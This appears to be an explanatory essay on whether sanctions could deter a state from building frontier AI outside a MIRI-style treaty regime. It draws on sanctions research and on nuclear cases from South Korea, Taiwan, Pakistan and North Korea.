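# Could sanctions deter a state from building frontier AI outside an international regime?

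## What sanctions would be asked to do

Economic sanctions are penalties that governments place on a state, its companies or its people to change what that state does. Governments have used them against invasions, coups and nuclear weapons programs, with mixed results. Some researchers now want governments to prepare sanctions for use over artificial intelligence. If many states agreed to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), one state might still become a defector by refusing to join, leaving or cheating. The agreement and the bodies that verify and enforce it make up a regime. Its members, the coalition, would have to deter defection or stop it from succeeding.

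No such regime exists, but there are drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's penalties are specific enough to examine.

### The MIRI agreement

The drafters believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. On that view, a partial halt would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

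The main limit is on training, the computation that turns data into a working model. Members would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025.

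Members would also require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a large model on a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be slow.

Outsiders would face export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods to certain buyers. The coalition would by default refuse licences for AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could trade chips with one another under tracking, but they would need the governing council's consent to transfer chipmaking equipment, because a state could join, build factories and then withdraw. The draft also requires authorization for sales to outsiders of any other chip made on a 28-nanometer process or better. That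 technology is well over a decade old, and chips of this class go into cars and household electronics. Full use of this power would therefore hurt the defector's whole economy as well as its AI projects.

In a separate post on states that stay outside, MIRI's governance team proposes further penalties. Members would ban imports of AI services from those states and restrict raw materials for AI hardware. They would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund or equip prohibited research anywhere, or to teach it, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. The main inducement to join would be access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses. Poorer countries would also get technical help and cost-sharing.

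Under the draft, if a state went ahead regardless, members would normally begin with trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then escalate to what the draft calls protective actions (cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware). Force is a last resort, though members could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. Sanctions would therefore have to make the state change course, or slow it down, before the coalition concluded that only sabotage or bombing would work.

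A state could leave the regime on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered sanctions and carried on with its weapons program.

The governing council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block a call for sanctions against itself while it held a seat. Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a council of fifteen that decides most matters by majority vote. That removes the veto but does not give the other thirteen members much economic power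 over the two largest economies.

Governments have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 the United States and China created a dialogue on "super intelligence", the White House's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Official statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, just after Washington tightened controls on chip exports to China, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these reported terms caps training or penalizes a third country.

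AI companies have gone further in their public statements. In September, several of their leaders called for slower development. President Trump indicated no interest, and China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). On November 30, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a "speed limit" on AI (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An agreement among companies to slow down would still leave open what to do about a state that refuses.

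### Who controls the hardware

MIRI's answer to that problem relies more on controlling chips than on causing economic harm. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make.

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips but outsource their manufacture, mostly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. Scher and colleagues note that the process behind most AI chips probably runs in only two or three plants. To print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, a plant needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two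 South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate that market. Other plants then package and test the parts and assemble them into servers.

Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a place where so few suppliers operate that they can cut others off. No single government controls them all, so an effective embargo needs the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to act together. Taiwan cannot easily sign a treaty alongside China, which claims the island as its own territory. The drafters suggest copying a workaround used for nuclear inspections. International inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

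MIRI concludes from this structure that partial membership would be good enough. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outside state would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. It could not replace its existing chips as they wore out or became obsolete. The conclusion is weakest if the outsider is China, which already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

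The embargo would also become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Suppose a defector loses half its chips over three years while its methods keep improving at that rate. Efficiency rises 27-fold, so the remaining chips can do what would have taken more than thirteen times the original stock. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. MIRI expects that a state short of computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through research alone. That may be right for a small country working from scratch, but it is less reassuring if researchers move there or if the defector can copy others' published methods.

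### Deterrence, compellence and denial

Sanctions could be used for deterrence, compellence or denial. Deterrence threatens a cost, such as a freeze on bank accounts, to stop a state from starting something. Compellence aims to make a state stop or undo what it has already begun. Both depend on the choices of the state's leaders. Denial withholds inputs that a program needs, such as chips, so that the program fails or slows whatever the leaders want.

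The condition for deterrence fits on one line. Leaders who weigh costs against gains will hold back if

*p* × *h* × *t* > *s* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that the coalition imposes the sanctions, *h* is the harm they do each year, and *t* is the number of years they last. *s* is the chance that the program succeeds, and *V* is what success is worth to the leaders. All five are the leaders' own estimates, and *h* includes only the harm the leaders care about, which may be far smaller than the harm to their population.

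As a hypothetical example, suppose the leaders see an even chance of sanctions that would cost 2 percent of national income a year for ten years. The expected cost is then 10 percent of one year's income. If they give the program a one-in-five chance of success, the threat deters them only if they value success at less than half a year's income. If an embargo on chips cuts that chance to one in twenty, the same threat deters them if they value success at less than two years' income. Denial achieves this by lowering *s*, without adding to the harm. It also makes the program likely to fail if the leaders go ahead anyway, which no threat can do.

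Compellence is harder than deterrence. Once sanctions are in place, *p* no longer matters, because the harm is already happening. The incentive to give in depends instead on how much of that harm would end if the state did so. Leaders gain nothing by stopping if they expect the coalition to keep the sanctions anyway, so the left side of the inequality needs a new factor, the chance that the coalition lifts the sanctions in return. A program that has made progress also has a higher *s* than one that exists only on paper.

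The formula is harder to apply to frontier AI than to ordinary disputes. It treats the length of the sanctions, *t*, as separate from the success of the program, but a government might expect advanced AI to give it the wealth or military power to break out of its isolation, which would shorten *t*. MIRI worries that a state which thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it will "dash for the finish line". Leaders who shared MIRI's view of the danger would put a negative value on success, *V*, and would need no sanctions to deter them. Sanctions would be needed only for leaders who think the danger is exaggerated and the benefits are real, and for them *V* could be very large.

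### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the standard source on how often sanctions succeed. It examined 204 episodes from the First World War onward and judged 34 percent of them at least partly successful. It scored each episode from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. Success rates varied with the demand, and giving up frontier AI would not be a modest one. About half the episodes with modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded, compared with about 30 percent of those seeking major changes of policy and about 20 percent of those seeking to disrupt a military adventure.

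The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that the second edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted five. Pape argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were trade disputes that did not belong in the count, and that three were too unclear to call. This put his success rate below 5 percent.

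Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the question each side asked. Hufbauer and his coauthors asked whether sanctions had contributed substantially to a good result, possibly alongside military pressure. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force, so he gave them no credit where a more convincing explanation was available. Elliott made this point in her reply to him. Pape's test is closer to what the MIRI draft needs, since its sanctions are supposed to make military action unnecessary. But the draft also openly keeps military action in reserve. If a defector gave way under sanctions because it feared bombing, Hufbauer and his coauthors would count that as a success, and Pape probably would not.

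Both counts leave out most threats that worked. A government that expects to give in is better off doing so before sanctions start, so the sanctions that go ahead have unusually many stubborn targets. This selection effect also matters for the nuclear record, where some states backed down under threat alone. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that many American attempts at economic pressure ended at the threat stage, with larger concessions than the sanctions that followed failed threats.

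Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi later assembled a much larger record, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset. Their 2014 update covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, including threats that no government carried out. Sanctions succeed more often in this dataset than in Pape's count, though how much more often depends on whether a negotiated settlement counts as success. A large share of the cases are trade disputes, in which the target might have to drop a tariff or a subsidy. Leaders can do that without giving up anything they regard as vital, so a high success rate for such threats is weak evidence about a government that sees frontier AI as the key to its future power. The dataset also cannot include states that never started a program because they expected sanctions.

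## Taiwan, South Korea and Pakistan under threat of sanctions

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear weapons program already under way, but have kept other states from starting one. His book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) extends the argument with case studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran.

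### Sanctions as a deterrent

According to this argument, the selection effect operates while leaders are still deciding whether to have a program. A government that relies heavily on the United States will hold back if it expects to lose American trade, aid or protection over a bomb program. A government with little to lose, or one that wants the bomb badly enough, will go ahead and accept the sanctions.

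Suppose twenty governments want nuclear weapons. Washington's threat of sanctions persuades fifteen of them not to start. The other five start anyway, Washington sanctions them, and one later gives up. The success rate is one in five if we count only the governments that Washington sanctioned, but sixteen in twenty if we count all those it threatened. The fifteen are very hard to identify, however, because a government that decides against a bomb seldom announces that it wanted one.

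Miller gets around this by comparing two periods. Until the mid-1970s, a friendly government had little reason to expect American sanctions over a nuclear program. Then India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Congress responded with three laws. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most economic and military aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment equipment without accepting international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended similar penalties to reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel) and to nuclear explosions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made full inspection a condition for buying American reactors and fuel. Presidents could still waive some of these penalties, but they could no longer quietly overlook a friendly government's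 program.

If the laws made the threat credible, dependence on the United States should have restrained states after 1976 much more than before. Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measured dependence by a country's trade with the United States, the American economic and military aid it received, and the number of American troops on its soil. In simplified form, the test looks like this:

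*likelihood of starting a program* = *a* + *bD* + *cL* + *d*(*D* × *L*)

*D* is dependence, and *L* is zero before the change in American policy and one after it. The full analysis also allows for other influences, such as membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coefficient *d* measures how much the effect of dependence changed once the threat was credible. It should be negative if Miller's argument is right, and he did find that dependent states became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the change.

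Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. For the later programs, it names Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions accounts for most of the decline.

Sanctions against programs already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent, Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Miller expects imposed sanctions to work only where leaders underestimated either how likely sanctions were or how much they would hurt. He puts South Korea and Taiwan in the first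 group because both had begun their programs before Congress acted.

Only about a dozen nuclear weapons programs began before 1980 and a couple afterward, so dating two or three of them differently could noticeably change the result. Other restrictions also took effect around the same time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty may explain some of the effect Miller attributes to American law.

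Miller's reply in the roundtable is fairly strong on both points. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough. The suppliers' restrictions applied to every state, but the states that stopped starting programs were those aligned with the United States. He doubts that export controls achieve much unless penalties back them up. This is a concern for the MIRI draft, which relies mostly on denial, although nuclear exporters in the 1970s were more numerous and less disciplined than the makers of advanced chips are now.

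Julia Macdonald raises a harder problem in the same exchange. Miller has little evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking, so he mostly infers from their behavior whether they believed the threat. But a government might believe it and carry on anyway, perhaps because it hoped to hide the work or expected the Americans to abandon it either way. Miller accepts the criticism and attributes the lack of evidence to closed archives and language barriers.

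### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and negotiated with Canada for a research reactor. Together, the plant and reactor would have given South Korea a source of plutonium. After the Indian test, American officials examined such purchases more closely, and by 1975 they were pressing Seoul to cancel the French contract.

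To press South Korea to cancel its planned reprocessing plant, the United States first held up export credit for the country's next nuclear power reactor, and Canada made its own reactor sales depend on the cancellation. When President Park's officials resisted, the American ambassador warned them that the wider security relationship was at stake. About 40,000 American troops were stationed in South Korea, North Korea kept a large army just across the border, and roughly 30 percent of South Korea's exports went to the United States. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976, though some weapons research continued until the end of that year. It kept its civilian nuclear power program, which grew into one of the largest in the world.

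Seoul gave way about five months before the Symington Amendment became law, so the statute cannot have changed Park's mind, which is a slight problem for Miller's account. American officials had made the threat credible without it, by blocking a loan and speaking plainly about the alliance. The laws mattered more later, because other governments could learn from them in advance what to expect.

Taiwan started its nuclear program in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. Its scientists bought a research reactor from Canada of the same type that produced the plutonium for India's device, built a small reprocessing laboratory, and approached European companies about a larger plant. Taiwan said the work was for civilian energy. In 1976 the United States demanded an end to reprocessing and warned that both nuclear cooperation and other ties were at risk. The government of Chiang Ching-kuo,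 then premier, promised to stop. After inspectors found further grounds for suspicion, the United States made a longer list of demands in 1977. Taiwan dismantled the laboratory, temporarily shut down the reactor, and sent plutonium back to the United States.

Taiwan had even more to lose than South Korea. It had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and had few friends besides the United States, which supplied most of its weapons. It was also building power stations with American reactors, which would need American fuel. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian nuclear power makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more costly. According to a Belfer Center summary of the research, states that sought weapons alongside an energy program were more likely to face American sanctions than states without one.

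A state building frontier AI outside the regime could be similarly vulnerable if its civilian economy depended on imported AI chips, but the pressure would build more slowly. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while chips already in a data center remain useful until they fail or become obsolete.

Taiwan did not stay deterred. During the 1980s its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research resumed secret weapons work and began building another facility that could separate plutonium. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), left for the United States with evidence of the work. Chiang, president since 1978, died the same month, and American officials told his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the reactor and dismantle the new facility. Nuclear cooperation was again at stake. American-designed power stations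 had been supplying around half of the island's electricity, and the United States bought about two-fifths of its exports. Lee agreed within weeks, and the reactor never ran again.

That second attempt is hard to explain if a credible threat deters dependent states. Taiwan had already seen the Americans carry their demands through in 1977, and it depended on them as much as ever. Macdonald's suggestions fit this episode well. The government may have thought it could hide the work, and it had new reasons to fear abandonment after the United States moved its embassy to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan. The program stopped in 1988 because an informer inside it revealed the work and Taiwan could not resist the pressure that followed. In the previous section's inequality, *p*, the chance of sanctions, therefore depends on the chance of being caught. A coalition that relied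 on threats would need to know what was happening inside a defector's data centers.

Taiwan and South Korea could also back down with little public embarrassment. Neither had admitted to having a nuclear weapons program, so each could describe ending it as a change in energy policy, and both kept their power reactors. A state that had announced frontier AI as a national goal would find it harder to back down quietly.

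### Pakistan

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons program in January 1972, weeks after India had defeated it in a war that turned East Pakistan into Bangladesh. It sought a reprocessing plant from France and also enriched uranium in centrifuges, using designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States suspended aid in 1977 over the French plant. France pulled out of the deal in 1978, under American pressure, and the aid resumed. Being denied the plant pushed Pakistan toward enrichment.

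In April 1979, after American intelligence identified an enrichment plant at Kahuta, President Carter's administration cut off aid again, this time under the Symington Amendment, which had made the threat law. The cutoff did not come close to persuading Pakistan's military government, under General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, to give up enrichment. The aid was worth only some tens of millions of dollars a year, and Pakistan faced a larger neighbor that had already tested a nuclear device.

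Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to a six-year, $3.2 billion aid package and sold Pakistan F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington Amendment for the same six years. In 1985 it passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificates until 1989, while Pakistan kept enriching uranium and learned how to build a weapon.

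Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in aid, along with F-16s it had already paid for. This was a far bigger loss than in 1979, but by then the program had largely succeeded, so the United States was asking Pakistan to give up a capability it already had. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests, even though President Clinton had offered it aid and the undelivered aircraft if it held back. Further sanctions followed automatically. The United States began to relax them within months, as Pakistan came close to defaulting on its debts. It lifted most of the rest after September 11, 2001, when it again needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

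Pakistan depended most on American support during the 1980s, so sanctions could have hurt it most then. But the war in Afghanistan, which had made Pakistan so dependent, also made the United States unwilling to impose them, and Zia could reasonably discount the threat. In the inequality, Pakistan's potential loss, *h*, had risen, while the probability of sanctions, *p*, had fallen close to zero.

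Miller sees the waivers as an exception that the war against the Soviet Union forced on Washington, not as a sign that it had stopped caring about proliferation. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in the roundtable, answers that a policy which always gives way to other interests is selective in practice, whatever policymakers intend. She lists several more cases in which Washington overlooked proliferation. Her argument is more convincing on deterrence, because deterrence depends on what a government expects Washington to do. Miller is more convincing when he argues that policy changed over time. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons, but afterward it often did, even allies.

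It is less clear that a steadier threat would have stopped Pakistan, because its fear of India was severe. The Afghan war prevented the one test that would have settled the question. Miller's thesis treats Pakistan, like Taiwan, as a case where a credible threat can halt an active program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the danger of sanctions. The French episode gives that view limited support, since the retreat was from one plant, not from the effort to build a bomb.

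Inducements failed for a related reason. Andrew Coe, also writing in the roundtable, points out that an offer works only if the other side expects to lose it by refusing. Pakistan expected American weapons and money whether or not it stopped enriching uranium, so offering them gave it no reason to stop. Miller replies that a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked, but the United States never made one.

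An AI coalition could easily meet the same problem. A defector might host a military base, supply an essential mineral or be an ally in a war that some members badly wanted to win. It could then expect the members that relied on it to seek an exemption for it, as the United States did for Pakistan. Automatic penalties would help, but members could still waive them, as Congress did with those it had written into American law.

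The problem would be worse if the coalition's leading members were rivals. Coe and Jane Vaynman, in work that Coe summarizes in the roundtable, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union in effect colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the Americans had let their friends have the bomb, the Soviets would have let theirs have it too, and both powers would have lost influence. On this account, sanctions on America's friends were credible partly because Moscow was restraining its own. The United States and China would need a similar understanding that neither will shelter a partner that builds frontier models outside the regime.

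### Military protection and open trade

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for both defense and exports, so their retreats do not show which kind of dependence mattered more. Miller's measure does not separate the two either, because it combines trade and aid with troops. The difference matters for an AI regime because several of the states most able to defect do not rely on any other state for their defense.

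Gene Gerzhoy thinks military protection was decisive. In a 2015 study of West Germany, which Miller reviewed in *Article Review 50* (2016), he argues that an ally in a dangerous region will want its own bomb however firm its protector's promises are, because promises can lapse. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. To stop such a state, the protector has to both threaten to abandon it and assure it that protection will continue if it complies. The threat works better when the ally is less able to defend itself alone.

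This fits South Korea closely. Park's program followed an American troop withdrawal, and he gave in when American officials put the alliance itself in question. When Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining ground troops, talk of a South Korean bomb revived. Such threats are dangerous because a state that expects to be abandoned anyway has more reason to want a weapon. In his review, Miller finds Gerzhoy persuasive on West Germany but asks how much assurance is enough. He also asks why allies failed to see the pressure coming, and suggests that the United States had no reputation for applying it before the 1970s.

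If Gerzhoy is right, the Taiwanese and South Korean cases provide little evidence about a state that defends itself. The United States has no troops in China or Russia that it could threaten to withdraw. A coalition could use this kind of pressure on an American ally tempted to build frontier AI in secret, but it would then be relying more on one member's alliances than on the whole group's sanctions.

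In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen argues that leaders who stake their political survival on exports and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, which would frighten investors and close markets. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the military and nationalist feeling have less to lose. On this view, the threat of sanctions works partly through the exporters and bankers who would suffer first, and the target's military position matters much less. Sarkar notes that this is close to Miller's finding that insulated states go ahead with nuclear weapons programs, but credits Miller with specifying better when sanctions will work.

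The timing favors Miller's account, because South Korea and Taiwan were already growing through exports when they sought the bomb. An outward-looking economy did not keep them from starting, but it may help explain why they gave in so quickly when the United States made them choose. Solingen's account is the most encouraging of the three for a coalition facing a state that needs no protector, because it suggests that losing markets could be enough. The coalition's combined trade would then matter, not only trade with the United States.

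The business interests that opposed a bomb program could well support a frontier AI program, at least until sanctions began to cost them more than the technology was worth. Nuclear weapons offered little to a company that exported shirts or televisions, but advanced AI might raise its productivity.

In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), Miller expects the United States to be able to keep Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons, because it protects them. Its influence over adversaries such as Iran depends on causing economic pain and convincing them that the pain will stop if they comply. He thinks this influence over adversaries is weakening as states learn to insulate their economies and come to distrust American promises.

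Distrust undermines deterrence as well as bargaining. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller points out that a threat deters a state only if holding back will spare it the penalty. Bell (2023) attributes much of the past American success to bipartisan agreement, which made commitments believable beyond a single presidency. South Korea and Taiwan could expect trade and American arms to continue if they stopped their nuclear weapons programs. A rival of the United States would have to believe that, if it held back, its access to chips and markets would continue under every government that might later come to power in the coalition's main members.

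## Why sanctions did not stop North Korea

North Korea had almost no American trade, aid or protection to lose when it set out to build nuclear weapons, so the threats that worked on South Korea and Taiwan had little effect on it. To make sanctions hurt, the United States needed the help of other governments, above all China's. The United States took more than twenty years to secure severe UN sanctions, and by then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices.

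### From the first crisis to the first test

In the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began to suspect that North Korea had separated more plutonium at its Yongbyon complex than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations.

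The result was the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In exchange, the United States, South Korea and Japan promised fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making bomb material, and first steps toward diplomatic recognition.

Neither side fully kept the bargain. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the Balance Right*, recount that North Korea stopped making plutonium but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. In the United States, Republicans in Congress turned against the deal, fuel oil arrived late and construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and extracted plutonium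 from the used fuel the inspectors had been watching.

The United States and North Korea came close to a second deal in September 2005, during talks that also included China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. North Korea agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. In the same week, the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of handling illicit North Korean money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business. North Korea boycotted the talks for about a year and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. It shut down the Yongbyon reactor in July 2007, soon after it got the money back.

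Because $25 million is a small sum for a government, the reaction suggests that North Korea's leaders cared a great deal about their access to foreign banks. But they responded to the pressure with a nuclear test as well as a return to the talks. North Korea ended the shutdown in 2009 by restarting plutonium production, and it tested a second device that May.

### The UN sanctions and what they cost

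The Security Council passed its first sanctions resolution, Resolution 1718, five days after the 2006 test. For the next decade the Council mostly restricted arms, nuclear and missile goods, luxury items, and named companies and officials, and left ordinary trade alone. It began to restrict ordinary trade in 2016, and in 2017 it banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles. Resolution 2397, in December 2017, capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, banned sales of machinery and electronics to the country, and required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

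North Korea publishes no economic statistics, so the usual figures are estimates by South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea.

| Year | Change in output | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.9% | $2.82 billion | $3.71 billion |
| 2017 | −3.5% | $1.77 billion | $3.78 billion |
| 2018 | −4.1% | $0.24 billion | $2.60 billion |
| 2019 | +0.4% | $0.28 billion | $2.97 billion |
| 2020 | −4.5% | $0.09 billion | $0.77 billion |

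Exports fell by about 90 percent between 2016 and 2018. Mining output shrank by 17.8 percent in 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's economic contraction in 2018*, though drought also contributed to that year's recession. The output figures are rough, and the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2017* (2018) advises against comparing them with other countries' figures because they rest on South Korean prices. The trade figures are more reliable because they come largely from North Korea's trading partners, but they leave out smuggling.

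Imports fell much less than exports. In 2018 North Korea bought $2.4 billion more in goods than it officially sold. Savings, Chinese credit, smuggling, workers' wages and theft could all have helped to cover the difference.

### Why the losses did not change the policy

A common explanation, that North Korea had too little trade to lose, is right about American sanctions, which could add almost nothing to an embargo dating from the Korean War. The explanation is much less convincing after 2017, because by then the country had lost most of its legal export income and still kept its weapons.

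A better explanation is that the people who lost income did not make the decisions. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand North Koreans, but the ruling family stayed in power. In 2020 the government closed its own borders to keep the pandemic out, and official trade fell to about $860 million, less than a third of what it had been under sanctions the year before. Output fell by 4.5 percent (NewsTomato, *지난해 북한 경제 3.5% 성장…1인당 국민소득 187.3만원*, 2026), a larger drop than in 2018. Leaders who accept such losses for public health and control are unlikely to give up nuclear weapons to avoid smaller ones.

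China could have imposed a much larger loss. Millar and colleagues put its share of North Korea's foreign trade at more than 80 percent, and it also supplies most of the country's oil. Chinese governments have disliked the nuclear program, but they have feared North Korea's collapse more, since it could send refugees into China and bring American troops to the border. China voted for all the sanctions resolutions through 2017 and enforced the export bans well enough for trade to fall sharply, but it never cut off the oil for long. In early 2003 it reportedly closed the pipeline for three days, citing a technical fault, and North Korea joined talks in Beijing that April. The closure may have influenced that decision, but attending talks is a small concession. Nobody knows what North Korea would have done if China had kept the pipeline closed.

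Evasion weakened the sanctions that China did support. North Korean ships switched off their transponders, moved coal and oil between vessels at sea, and sailed under false names. Millar and colleagues describe a worldwide network of front companies and money launderers that stayed ahead of attempts to shut it down, helped by lax enforcement in China. Coal exports have since rebounded, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to a human rights group's research reported in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

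North Korea also earns money from workers it sends abroad. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), a report by a monitoring team of eleven governments, estimates that they earned the state between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Even the lower figure is more than all of North Korea's recorded exports in 2019. The government takes 80 to 90 percent of the workers' wages. Between 20,000 and 70,000 of them are still in China, years after the deadline for sending them home.

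Cryptocurrency theft now brings in more than the workers do. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, according to the security company CrowdStrike (Fortune, 2026). Most of it came from one exchange, Bybit, which they entered through a software developer's laptop. In October 2026 they stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. By late November American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of that, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). The remaining $3 billion or so equals more than a tenth of North Korea's estimated annual output, although the hackers will lose part of it in laundering. North Korea built the bomb before it was stealing on this scale, but the thefts help to explain how the government can afford to keep expanding its arsenal.

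All these sources of money would matter less if North Korea's rulers were willing to trade their nuclear weapons away. They appear to believe their survival depends on the weapons, and their officials often mention Iraq and Libya, whose leaders had no nuclear weapons when foreign forces helped overthrow them. These statements are weak evidence, because a government under sanctions gains by seeming unwilling to compromise. North Korea's conduct in negotiations is better evidence.

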